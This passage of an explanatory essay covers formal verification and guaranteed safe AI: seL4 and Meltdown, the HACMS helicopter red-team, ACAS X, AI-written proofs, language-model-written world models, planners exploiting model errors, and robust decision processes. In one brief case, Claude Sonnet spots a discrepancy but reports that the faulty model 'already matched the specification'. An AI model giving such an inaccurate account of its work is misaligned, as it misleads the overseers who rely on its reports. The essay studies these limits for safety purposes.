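Meltdown, a processor flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2018, broke confidentiality by letting an ordinary program read the kernel's memory on most Intel chips of the time. These chips, like many processors, save time by carrying out instructions before they finish checking whether the program has permission. They discard the results if the check fails, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory, and a program can read those traces by timing its own memory accesses.

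seL4's confidentiality theorem covers ARM and RISC-V, while Meltdown mainly affected Intel's x86 chips, so Meltdown did not refute the theorem. But Spectre, a related attack disclosed at the same time, also worked on ARM chips. The kernel's developers quickly added a defence against Meltdown on x86. But when researchers looked for ways to clear such traces on x86 and ARM processors, they found that some parts of the processor offered none, so no kernel could close those channels.

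Both attacks exploited assumptions that the developers had written down, but writing them down had done little to reveal the danger. "The hardware works correctly" takes one line to state but covers billions of transistors, so a reader who wants to challenge it has no idea where to start. A narrower assumption, such as "each message fits into one packet", is much easier to test.

### An attack on a helicopter

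DARPA, the American military's research agency, put seL4 under sustained attack in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One test vehicle was Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt the helicopter's software on seL4, which isolated programs from one another.

In 2015, a team of professional hackers spent six weeks trying to take over the helicopter. They began with access to one part of its computer system, which is more access than a real intruder could expect. They could not break out of that part or disrupt the flight controls.

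The proofs established that one compartment could not interfere with another, provided the assumptions held. They did not address how well the helicopter would fly. The attack tested the assumptions as well as the proofs, because someone attacking a real machine can exploit a fault in either. Six weeks' work by one team can't rule out a cleverer attack, but ordinary software rarely survives such a test.

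### Advice to pilots

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. When another aircraft comes too close, the system advises the pilot to climb, to descend, not to climb or not to descend. Its designers computed the advice in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and stored it in a large table.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins built a simpler model for a proof. In their main version, the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, and the pilot follows the advice with at least a stated vertical acceleration. They worked out when each piece of advice would keep the two aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and they checked the reasoning with a theorem prover. In 2015 they reported comparing these conditions with the actual table and finding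 that, in some situations, a pilot who followed the table's advice could still come that close.

Verification succeeded here because it found the faults during development. Finding them also required a less complete model than a guarantee would. Aircraft often fly straight, so advice that leads to a near-collision with one that does is a real fault, even if the model is crude. But a model used to certify that advice is safe has to allow for everything the other aircraft might do, including a turn.

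The model must also be right about how pilots respond to advice. In 2002, the crew of a Russian airliner over Überlingen, Germany, received an instruction to climb from the older system that ACAS X is meant to replace. They followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead. The crew of a cargo aircraft was also descending, as its own system had advised. The two aircraft collided and 71 people died. Nobody had proved the older system safe in this way, but a proof that assumed pilots would follow the system's advice would not have covered this collision.

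### Proofs that AI systems wrote

AI systems can now write such proofs far faster than people, so the record is starting to include their work. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression software, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes an attempt to break it in April 2026. kirancodes had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, search the code for bugs, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up.

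Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. But a 156-byte file whose stated size was several exabytes could crash the program, because the program tried to reserve that much memory. The crash was in the part that reads archive files, for which the agents had proved no theorems. The same kind of file exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

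In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced a much larger project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved for 239 of these test programs that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The small kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

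EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that cover each program only when it runs in a single thread, as one self-contained file, on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux. They don't cover a phone app that uses one of the libraries on an ARM chip with several threads. They also don't rule out other bugs in the libraries, including wrong answers, since a decompressor that always returned an empty file would never crash.

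Verification is still valuable despite those limits. Claude's proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While writing them, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a vulnerability in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Anyone who installs the repaired versions benefits, whatever processor they use. The project took a few weeks, whereas verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years.

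Eight days later, the security firm Zellic announced a proof for x86, the kind of processor in most laptops and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes it as the first published machine-checked proof to cover everything a Linux process does while running a compiled x86 program of a common type. Because the proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. Leip notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. So even among processors, most people need a proof about one that is harder to model.

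Customers can easily misjudge what a proof covers. In February 2026, Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified code. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) quotes Cryspen's answer that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code. That could be true even if all five vulnerabilities were real, because anyone who installed the libraries also got unverified code. A similar question arose over SP1, a virtual machine whose core components a team had verified in Lean. Gunton reviewed what the team had established and described further gaps that had gone unnoticed.

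### Why computers are the favourable case

In these cases, verification removed most of the faults that the theorems covered, and the remaining faults clustered where verified code interacted with something else. Part of this pattern could be due to where people looked for faults, or to developers taking less care over code they didn't plan to verify. But Fonseca and colleagues searched hard for protocol bugs, and Csmith concentrated on the part of CompCert that held up best, so it is reasonable to conclude that the proofs explain most of the pattern.

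A distributed system has a small boundary, the few hundred lines where the program meets the network and the disk. In a world model of roads, diseases or crowds, the boundary includes nearly every statement about tyres or people, because each is an assumption that no proof covers. Such assumptions failed even for network packets, whose behaviour engineers have documented for decades, so they will probably fail more often for pedestrians, though we can't estimate how much more often from the software failures.

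Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to rule out certain faults in the design of the onboard software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, which also depended on the parachute, the weather and the electronics. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for around a fifth of the risk. On those rough figures, flawless software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%, which is well worth having on an expensive mission but does not guarantee success.

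Computers are also unusually easy to test. Claude could run lean-zip 105 million times in less than a day, starting from the same state each time. Yang and colleagues could find errors by comparing compilers, without knowing the right answer, because every C compiler is supposed to follow the same written standard. There is no such standard for how a crowd should behave, and researchers can't return a city to an earlier state to repeat a test.

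Repairs are easier too. When Csmith exposed the bugs in CompCert's front end, the developer could extend the proofs to cover more of it. Researchers at MIT have since gone further with a small kernel called xv6. Their proof relies on a model of the processor that includes power failures, devices that write directly to memory, and each step the processor takes to carry out an instruction. They could write such a model because the processor's designers had recorded what it was supposed to do. No such record exists for a frozen road, because nobody designed it.

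## How faithful are the world models that language models write?

Unlike a frozen road, a game such as chess has rules that anyone can look up, so researchers can check a language model's world model of the game against the actual rules. Most of the evidence so far on how well language models write world models comes from games, and it probably makes the method look better than evidence from roads or hospitals would.

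### From a rulebook to a program

A code world model is a world model written as an executable program. For a game, it has functions that list the legal moves in a position, return the position that follows a given move, and report whether the game is over and who won. If some cards are face down, another function works out what each player can see.

A planner then uses the program to choose moves. The usual planner is Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the program to simulate many continuations of the game and concentrates on the moves that have gone well so far. It doesn't use the real game during the search, so the program's accuracy limits how good its choices can be.

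*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) is a main source of the method for games. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, the written rules of a game and the records of five games, and asked it for a Python program. Their software turned each recorded move into tests. Starting from the recorded position, the program had to produce the recorded next position and rewards, and the right list of legal moves. When a test failed, the software sent the error back to the language model, which tried again until the program passed every test or the budget ran out. The share of tests that a program passes is its transition accuracy, and researchers usually accept a program once this reaches 100%.

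Gemini wrote correct models of all five games in which the players can see everything, including two that Lehrach and colleagues had invented so that the games couldn't have appeared in its training data. In nine of ten games, a planner using the programs Gemini wrote beat or matched Gemini choosing its own moves.

Games with hidden cards were harder. Lehrach and colleagues tested the finished programs on 10,000 further transitions from games in which some players moved at random and others planned competently. In Hand of War, one of the invented games, a program that had passed all its original tests predicted 98% of the new transitions correctly. For gin rummy, which has several stages of scoring, the program still failed about a fifth of its original tests after 500 calls to the language model.

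The results got worse when the records left out the hidden cards, as they would for a player who never saw an opponent's hand. Lehrach and colleagues then had to drop every test that depended on those cards, but they could still test whether the program found a hidden history that explained what the player saw. In a bargaining game, the program passed all of these tests while Gemini was writing it, but only 67% of the tests on new games.

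These researchers had a correct version of each game to test against, but nobody has one for most of the world. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, developed checks that don't need a correct version. They run a program through 100 random games and look for crashes and contradictions, such as an unfinished game with no legal moves. They then compare the program with about five sample games written by another language model from the same rules. This is useful for a new game, but if the rulebook leaves out a rule, the sample games will probably leave it out too.

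### Programs that run but don't match

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked whether a world model that runs is also faithful. They wrote 44 scenarios: ten toy environments for testing their scoring method, nine small games, eleven practical dilemmas over things like scarce resources, and fourteen situations in which local customs matter. Five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then wrote 410 world models of the games, dilemmas and cultural situations. Each world model listed the players, the possible states, the actions, the probabilities of what would happen next, and what each player would observe.

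| Scenarios | World models | Passed the mechanical audit | Mean structural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 135 | 134 | 0.366 |
| Practical dilemmas | 135 | 104 | 0.432 |
| Cultural situations | 140 | 125 | 0.553 |

The mechanical audit checks that a model runs, that its probabilities sum to one, and that its states and actions fit together. The structural score compares the model with a reference. For the games, Djaffal and colleagues had written a reference model of each one, and their software matched up the players, states and actions whatever their names and compared everything that could happen in the first three steps. Coverage is how much of the reference the model reproduces, and precision is how much of the model the reference supports. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a model needs both to do well. (The other two rows use a looser comparison, so their scores can't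 be set against the first.)

Of the 135 game models, 134 passed the audit, but only 28 matched the reference exactly, and half scored below about 0.18. Asking again didn't reliably help. Each language model wrote a model of each game three times from an identical prompt, and all three attempts matched the reference in only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game.

The language models mostly erred by adding things. One game had two levels of bid, and the scenario ruled out inventing others, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a model with four levels and 101 states. The model ran without errors, but a planner using it would be solving a different game. All 27 of Opus 5's game models passed the audit, but only one matched its reference.

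Some of these differences are surely legitimate. One modeller may use a single state for the end of a game while another uses a separate state for each winner, even if they agree on the rules. Such choices lower a model's score. Djaffal and colleagues wrote one toy model by hand that scored only 0.68, which they explained by saying that it divided events more finely than the reference did. All five language models also scored badly on some of the same games, which suggests that those games can reasonably be formalised in several ways.

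The number of faithful models could therefore be well above 28. It could also be lower, because the comparison stopped after three steps and would have missed any later error. Djaffal and colleagues had designed a human review that could help settle this but hadn't yet run it. They also hadn't measured whether the differences would lead a planner to worse decisions.

In the practical dilemmas, four of the five language models made the opposite mistake. They left out most of what the criteria called for (coverage between 0.21 and 0.38), though most of what they included belonged there (precision between 0.77 and 0.86). Omissions are usually more dangerous for a safety proof, because if the world model omits a bystander, the proof may certify a plan that injures them, while an imaginary hazard may block a safe plan. Additions can also be dangerous if they give the AI system options it doesn't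 have. For example, a proof might rely on the system calling a supervisor who isn't there.

Small changes of wording may also alter a model. Djaffal and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 a scenario in which a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence attached. When the prompt set this in India, Llama wrote a model in which the robot could go from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. When the prompt used a Native American setting in the United States, Llama wrote a model with a chain of 16 states. But the researchers took only one sample for each setting, and answers to identical prompts also vary, so the change of setting may not have caused the difference.

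### One missing rule

A low structural score doesn't show how much harm a model would do in use. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured the harm by having planners play against each other. They played a small version of chess that Lehrach and colleagues had invented, in which each side has infantry, cavalry and a general on a five-by-five board and wins by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added a tie-break to replace the draw after 100 moves, counting both players' moves. If both generals are still alive at that point, the player with more pieces wins.

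When both players moved at random, the tie-break decided only 76 of 3,000 games, or about 2.5%. A model without this rule can therefore easily score 100% on a sample of random games.

An agent that planned with that model, without the tie-break, won 40.4% of its games against an opponent that knew all the rules and searched just as hard, counting a draw as half a win. When both sides knew all the rules, the figure was 49.5%. Each figure comes from 2,400 games, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Checking more positions for accuracy wouldn't have raised much alarm either, because the incomplete model was right about at least 98% of the positions that its planner visited, and its few errors were in the positions that decided close games.

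Aguilar Martín wrote the incomplete model in this experiment by hand, so that it differed from the true game in exactly one rule. A second experiment used models that GPT-5.4-mini had written from a rulebook without the tie-break. Nine of the 20 models reached 100% on their samples, and none of those nine samples contained a game decided by the tie-break. The samples for ten other models did contain such a game, and none of those ten models reached 100%. The win rate with the nine passing models was only 34.5%, about 15 percentage points below their baseline. This drop was larger than in the first experiment, probably because the models had other small faults. When GPT-5.4-mini had the full rulebook, all 20 models passed, and the win rate was only 2.4 points below the baseline.

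### Why a planner goes where the tests did not

Random players lose their generals early, while competent players protect them, so games between competent players last longer and reach the move limit far more often. In one set of games, 43% of games between planners reached the limit, compared with 3% between random players. The planner was therefore using the model in longer, more careful games than those in the sample used to test it.

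Planning can also steer a system towards its model's mistakes. A planner picks the option its model rates highest, so it tends to pick options that the model overrates. Researchers call this model exploitation. Suppose a delivery vehicle plans its routes with a model in which every road is dry, and the shortest route crosses a bridge that is often icy. Test drivers who choose routes at random might cross the bridge once in a thousand trips, but the planner would send the vehicle over it every day.

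Aguilar Martín gives a formula for how much harm random testing lets through:

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N

The rarity is the probability that the missing rule shows up in one random game. If the N test games are independent, the probability that it shows up in none of them is (1 − rarity)^N. The play cost is how much the planner loses when the rule is missing from its model. In the first experiment this was 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091, or about nine games in a hundred.

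With a rarity of 2.5% and 20 test games, the tests miss the rule with probability 0.975²⁰, or about 0.60. The danger is 0.091 × 0.60, which is about 0.055. With 200 games, the probability of a miss falls to about 0.006 and the danger to about 0.0006. (Aguilar Martín's own table uses a rounder play cost of 0.12, so its figures are somewhat higher.)

So more testing helps a lot, provided the rule isn't too rare. If the tie-break decided one random game in a thousand, 200 test games would miss it 82% of the time, and the danger would still be above 0.07. Testing is also more likely to miss a rule when the model leaves out many of them. If it leaves out a hundred independent rules, each with a 2.5% chance of appearing in any one test, there is a 47% chance that at least one never appears in 200 tests.

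The formula explains when random testing fails, but it is hard to use to decide when to stop testing, because anyone who knew about the missing rule and how often it applied would add it to the model. A long run of clean tests does limit how common any missed rule can be, but only when situations arise as they did in the tests. Missing a rule here means losing some board games, but a 0.6% chance of overlooking one might be far too high if it could get people killed.

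### When random tests were enough

Aguilar Martín first looked for this failure in three small games with complete rulebooks and didn't find it. Each model either failed its sample tests or was right, or very nearly right, in the positions the planner reached. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check completely, and a model that had passed the random tests was correct in all 5,478 reachable positions, apart from a quirk in finished games that wouldn't affect any planner.

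Aguilar Martín found it surprisingly hard to invent a rule that was important but rare in random play. In Connect Four, the rules that strongly affected a planner also decided between 12% and 38% of random games, so 40 random games would almost certainly include an example. He found that if a planner can bring something about on purpose, random players usually do so by accident. The chess variant was an exception because its games last much longer under careful play than under careless play.

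The tie-break experiment therefore shows that the failure can happen, but gives little evidence of how common it is. It will probably be more common where skilled behaviour looks least like random behaviour. That is a worry for guaranteed safe AI, because the systems that most need a gatekeeper are the ones that can carry out long plans that random actions would almost never produce.

### More examples did not repair the model

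Aguilar Martín tried several ways of using examples to get language models to add a missing rule, and none worked. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version each received 54 real transitions that depended on the tie-break, with up to 12 rounds of correction. The world models they wrote stayed at about 96% accuracy and never included the rule. With 120 artificial positions in place of the real ones, the accuracy of the larger model's program fell to 0.4%. When the rulebook stated the rule, the language model coded it correctly at the first attempt.

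A fault in the experiment could have explained the missing rule. Aguilar Martín discovered that the error messages had been cutting off the correct answers, so the language models had been given almost none of the evidence. After the messages were fixed, all 12 new attempts still lacked the rule, though nine of the programs were right about nearly everything else. In a small trial, Claude Sonnet identified the discrepancy but concluded that calling such games a draw "already matched the specification".

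No learner, human or machine, can avoid this failure if the sample contains no example of the rule, because world models with and without the rule fit the sample equally well. When the sample does contain examples, the failure is a limitation of the language models tested. A person who saw the larger army win at move 100 several times would probably guess the rule. Aguilar Martín tested mainly one family of language models, tried two others only a handful of times, and says stronger ones may succeed.

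Choosing better examples might help. *Mind-Studio* (2026) describes a system that favours transitions in which an object changes or an event occurs, so that routine movement doesn't fill the language model's prompt. But the system can select only from recorded transitions, so it won't find a rule that doesn't appear in any of them.

### A single game that caught the error

Aguilar Martín did find a test that worked, in a game called Beacon. Each of the two players has a secret number, 0 or 1, and makes eight moves. At each move, the player's own number determines which of two options is safe, and the other option loses at once. Each player can therefore work out the opponent's number by watching. After eight safe moves each, both players guess the other's number, and a player wins if only their guess is correct.

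Two random players reach the guessing round only if 16 coin tosses all come out right, which happens once in 65,536 games. Aguilar Martín wrote a model by hand that was correct except in that round, where it reversed the opponent's number. The model passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but a player using it lost all 1,200 games against a player with the correct model.

Aguilar Martín then replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent planners that used the correct rules. That game reached the guessing round and exposed four errors, which were the only reason the model failed the test.

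This is the most encouraging finding in the study, because it suggests that a little well-placed testing can be more useful than a lot of testing elsewhere. But Beacon is an artificial game, and the test needed the correct rules twice, first to guide the competent planners and then to recognise the errors. If people had the correct rules of the world, they wouldn't need a language model to write them. To run the same test on a real vehicle, somebody would have to let a competent driver or planner control it on real roads and observe what happened.

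A second method, which didn't depend on skilled play, used a program to search the true game for positions where the model was wrong. The program tried the deepest positions first and found an error after examining 17. Beacon is unusually easy to search because every wrong move ends the game. In most games the number of positions grows exponentially with depth, so a search that finds no errors proves little unless it has covered every position.

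### World models inside neural networks

A neural network that learns to predict sequences may form a world model internally. Researchers can't read this model as code, so they test it through the network's behaviour or try to interpret the network's internal activity.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes contained impossible streets and flyovers across other streets. The networks also performed much worse when forced to take detours.

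They explain with a simple game why the share of legal moves is a poor guide. Players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no model of the board, but it will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because a column is hardly ever full.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside one of the taxi networks and concluded that it contained an accurate map after all. They could read the taxi's position from the network's internal activity for almost every intersection, and when they edited that position to one beside the destination, the network usually chose the turn that led there. The failures came from its tracking of the taxi's position, which tended to go wrong on long rides that were still far from their destination. Such cases made up 0.1% of positions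 in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the test.

So Vafa and colleagues were wrong that the map was missing, at least in this network, but right that its routes were unreliable. The network left the street grid on 8.5% of ordinary test rides and on 25.6% of those with repeated forced detours. The cause was again that the rides the network had learned from differed from those the researchers used it on.

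Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks to predict chess moves. On ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then wrote an opponent that plays only legal moves but picks the ones most likely to provoke an illegal reply. It provoked illegal moves from every network, and against most of them it succeeded from nearly all of its 1,000 starting positions.

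A few networks seemed much sturdier, including one that had learned from 16 million games between people. The opponent beat it in this way just under 40% of the time from familiar openings, but 86% of the time after 60 random legal moves. The network had apparently learned to stay in the kinds of positions that people usually reach, where it seldom had to rely on the rules.

Balogh and Jelasity could often read the correct board from the internal activity of one of these networks even as it made a move that was illegal on that board. In most of the networks, the readable board seemed to have little influence on the choice of move, unlike the map in the taxi network. Anyone who finds an accurate picture of the world inside a network therefore still has to show that the network uses it.

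### Where the remaining error goes

A program has an advantage over these networks because it stores the simulated world's state exactly from one step to the next. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) compared programs written by a language model with a language model's own step-by-step predictions on three small simulated worlds, such as a software team working through a backlog. The programs were exact on all 24 test runs of 20 steps. The step-by-step predictions accumulated small errors, and none of the 24 runs was exact.

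For these worlds, the researchers stated the rules and the language model only had to code them. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that a verified program can still differ from the world it models. Once the program follows the stated rules exactly, any remaining error must be in the rules themselves or in perception, the step that turns observations into values for the program's variables.

This seems right, but the condition is hard to meet. Schwoebel and colleagues accept a program if it runs and never breaks stated constraints, such as that a queue's length is never negative. When a small language model wrote the programs, every one passed these checks but none was correct in all its branches, so "verified" can mean much less than a reader would expect.

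Errors in a world's rules can also spread to models trained in that world. Schwoebel and colleagues used their worlds to train other language models, and warn that a world with subtly wrong rules is a "confidently-wrong teacher". In one experiment, a language model trained on 128 correct worlds solved 40% of the problems in worlds it hadn't seen, but only 6% after training with corrupted answers.

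The braking model was wrong on ice because of an error in its rules. An engineer could correct that with a separate braking range for each kind of surface. But if the camera mistook black ice for wet asphalt, the program would get the stopping distance wrong even with correct rules, because it would use the range for wet asphalt.

Tests of transition accuracy can't catch that kind of mistake, because they start from a complete and correct description of the situation. Aguilar Martín showed this with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. When the rulebook omitted that fact, a language model wrote a program that scored 100% on transitions but was right about what the players could see only 2% of the time.

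## Can a deliberately cautious model give a guarantee without being exact?

Most of the programs in those tests predicted a single result for each move, so one missing rule was enough to make them wrong. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model can allow for what its author doesn't know. Ammann gives the example of a model in which a temperature may take any value below 50 degrees. That model can't forecast the temperature, but if it is true, it is enough to prove that a machine rated for 50 degrees won't overheat.

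### From a loose model to a firm guarantee

A sound over-approximation is a model that allows at least everything the real system can do, and perhaps more. To state this exactly, let an outcome be the next state of the world together with whatever the system's sensors then report. Let W(s, a) be the set of outcomes that can really occur when the system takes action a in state s, and let M(s, a) be the set that the model allows. The model is sound if

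W(s, a) ⊆ M(s, a) for every state s and every action a,

where ⊆ means that every member of the first set is also in the second. Because outcomes include sensor reports, a sound model has to allow for a camera that mistakes black ice for wet asphalt.

Now suppose a verifier has proved that a policy π is safe under M. That is, if the system begins in one of the starting states that M lists and follows π, no sequence of allowed outcomes ever includes a forbidden state. If the real starting state is on the list, then π is also safe in the world. The proof is by induction over time steps:

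- At the start, the real history consists only of the starting state, which M allows.
- Suppose M allows everything that has happened up to step t. The policy chooses its action from what it has observed so far, so it takes the same action a that it would take in the model. The real outcome belongs to W(s, a), and therefore to M(s, a). So M also allows everything that has happened up to step t + 1.
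- M therefore allows the real history at every step. The verifier has shown that no history M allows includes a forbidden state, so the real history doesn't include one either.

The proof uses no probabilities, and it holds however π was found. The second point matters because planners in the games did badly by relying on the parts of a model that were wrong. A sound model can be wrong only by allowing outcomes that can't happen. A planner that searches it for mistakes will find imaginary dangers, but it won't find a dangerous plan that looks safe in the model.

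The model can also be much coarser than the world. The braking model records a speed and a distance but omits details such as the temperature of each tyre. Dalrymple and colleagues handle this with a relation that matches each real situation to one or more of the model's descriptions. The induction still works if, whenever a real situation fits a description, the next real situation fits one of the descriptions the model allows to follow it.

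### Ranges, sets of probabilities and the worst case

"Between 4 and 8 m/s²" is an example of nondeterminism. The range doesn't specify whether 5 is more likely than 7, so a proof has to cover both. Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people this way, with a set of possible behaviours for each person, because they doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. The verifier must then show that the policy is safe for every behaviour in the set.

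Sometimes a modeller can put bounds on a probability but can't give its exact value. A road authority might be confident that between 1% and 5% of January stops happen on ice, but have no reason to prefer any figure within that range. Imprecise probability represents this knowledge with a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The usual rule is to find each action's worst expected result over the set, then choose the action for which that result is best.

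*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates the rule with an urn that holds an unknown mixture of balls. A ticket pays 100 if the next ball is red. If the probability of red could be as low as 0.3, a cautious buyer will pay at most 30. Many people would rather bet on an urn they know is half red than on one whose mixture they don't know. No single probability explains this preference, because by symmetry the chance of red in the unknown urn would also be a half.

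For decisions that follow one another, the standard tool is the robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process gives, for each state and action, a reward and the exact probability of each next state. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain that the robust version replaces the exact probabilities with an uncertainty set, and treats the choice within that set as the move of an opponent, "nature", who wants the system to do badly. The value V of a state is then the most that the system can be sure of getting on average, and a computer finds it by repeating the calculation

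V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + min over P of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

until the values settle. Here r is the reward, s′ runs over the possible next states, and P runs over the uncertainty set. If the set consists of an interval for each probability, the minimum is easy to find. The program sorts the next states from worst to best and gives the worst ones as much probability as their intervals permit.

Planning for the worst case can change which plan looks best. Suppose a delivery vehicle can cross a bridge, with an estimated crash risk of 1 in 5,000, or take a detour, with an estimated risk of 1 in 2,000. A planner that uses these estimates will choose the bridge. But if ice means the bridge's risk could be as high as 1 in 100, while the detour's is at most 1 in 1,000, a robust planner, which compares worst cases, will choose the detour.

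The modeller also has to decide whether uncertain conditions in different places are linked. Suppose there is ice on exactly one of two bridges, nobody knows which, and a vehicle has a 1 in 100 chance of skidding off an icy bridge. A route over both bridges carries a risk of 1 in 100. A model that treats each bridge separately must allow for ice on both, which nearly doubles the worst-case risk. The separate treatment is still sound, and Suilen and colleagues report that it keeps the calculation tractable when the uncertainty sets are convex. With arbitrary links between states, even evaluating a single policy becomes NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Some of the excess caution in these models therefore comes from keeping the calculation tractable, and better knowledge of the roads wouldn't remove it.

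In a robust decision process, the modeller fixes one uncertainty set in advance. Infra-Bayesianism, which Diffractor and Vanessa introduced in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, lets the system consider many hypotheses and learn from experience which to rely on. Each hypothesis describes the world only in part, for instance "braking never falls below 2 m/s²", and the system assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open. The theory also covers surroundings that react to the system's policy, such as drivers who learn how an automated car behaves and take advantage of it. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working prototype, for small problems in which the state never changes, and it did better in the worst case than conventional learners. The theory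 needs a weaker assumption than usual, but in Kosoy and Pathak (2026), *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, one of the partial descriptions still has to be true. They found a fast learning method for one special case and proved that several small generalisations of it are NP-hard.

### What caution costs on the road

The original braking model failed on ice because the vehicle could brake at only 2 m/s², and the model's minimum was 4. The obvious repair is to allow braking as weak as 1 m/s². At 20 m/s with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the worst-case stopping distance is then 10 + 400/(2 × 1) = 210 metres. A vehicle that keeps 210 metres of clear road will stop on the same ice with 100 metres to spare.

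It will also keep 210 metres clear on a dry afternoon in July. The table's last column shows how many vehicles could pass a point in one lane each hour if they all kept the required distance (ignoring vehicle length).

| Weakest braking allowed | Clear road needed at 20 m/s | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 60 m | 1,200 |
| 2 m/s² | 110 m | about 650 |
| 1 m/s² | 210 m | about 340 |
| 0.5 m/s² | 410 m | about 180 |
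| 0 | No distance is enough | 0 |

Alternatively, the vehicle could keep the 60-metre gap and slow down to about 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h.

The model in the last row allows for a vehicle that cannot brake at all. It covers every road surface, but a gatekeeper that used it would never let the vehicle set off. A more extreme model allows any action to lead to any outcome. It is a sound over-approximation of every possible world, but no policy is safe under it, including the backup policy. Soundness alone is therefore trivial to achieve. The difficulty is in writing a sound model that still rules out enough outcomes to prove something useful.

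Pedestrians are harder to model cautiously than ice. At 10 m/s, with braking of at least 4 m/s², the vehicle needs up to 3 seconds and 17.5 metres to stop. A pedestrian running at 3 m/s covers 9 metres in that time. If the model lets every pedestrian run in any direction at any moment, the vehicle must slow down whenever someone is within 9 metres of the road just ahead, which is nearly always the case on a busy street. The RSS rules avoid this by assuming that other road users stay within reasonable limits. This assumption makes the rules usable but the model unsound, because some people do run into the road.

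Engineers can often recover much of the lost usefulness by making the range depend on conditions. The vehicle might use 4 to 8 m/s² when its thermometer reads above 5°C, and 1 to 8 m/s² otherwise. It would then need 210 metres only in cold weather. But the guarantee now also depends on the vehicle never braking at less than 4 m/s² when the thermometer reads above 5°C. A diesel spill in July or a broken thermometer could make this false. In general, removing an outcome from M(s, a) makes the model more useful but adds another assumption that has to be true.

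### Soundness is itself a claim about the world

Even the 210-metre rule isn't sound for every icy road, because the modeller doubled the margin for ice but forgot about hills. On level ice with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the vehicle can brake at about 2 m/s². On a downhill slope of 1 in 10, gravity cancels about half of that, leaving about 0.98 m/s². The vehicle then needs about 215 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle.

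No checker would have caught this, because the condition W(s, a) ⊆ M(s, a) compares a mathematical object with the world. M(s, a) is written down, but there is no complete list of what W(s, a) contains. Rowhammer, for example, produced an outcome outside the set that seL4's hardware model allowed.

The induction therefore reduces how much people need to find out, but it still depends on evidence. They need to know only that the vehicle never brakes at less than 1 m/s², rather than how hard it brakes on every surface, as an exact model would require. A single stop at 0.9 m/s² would refute this limit. Some limits of this kind have excellent support. For example, a robot arm bolted to the floor can't reach further than its own length, whatever its software does. People can also change the world to fit the model, for example by closing the steep road whenever the temperature falls below 5°C.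 This is probably the best way to get a sound model that is also useful, but it works only where somebody controls the surroundings.

### An error budget

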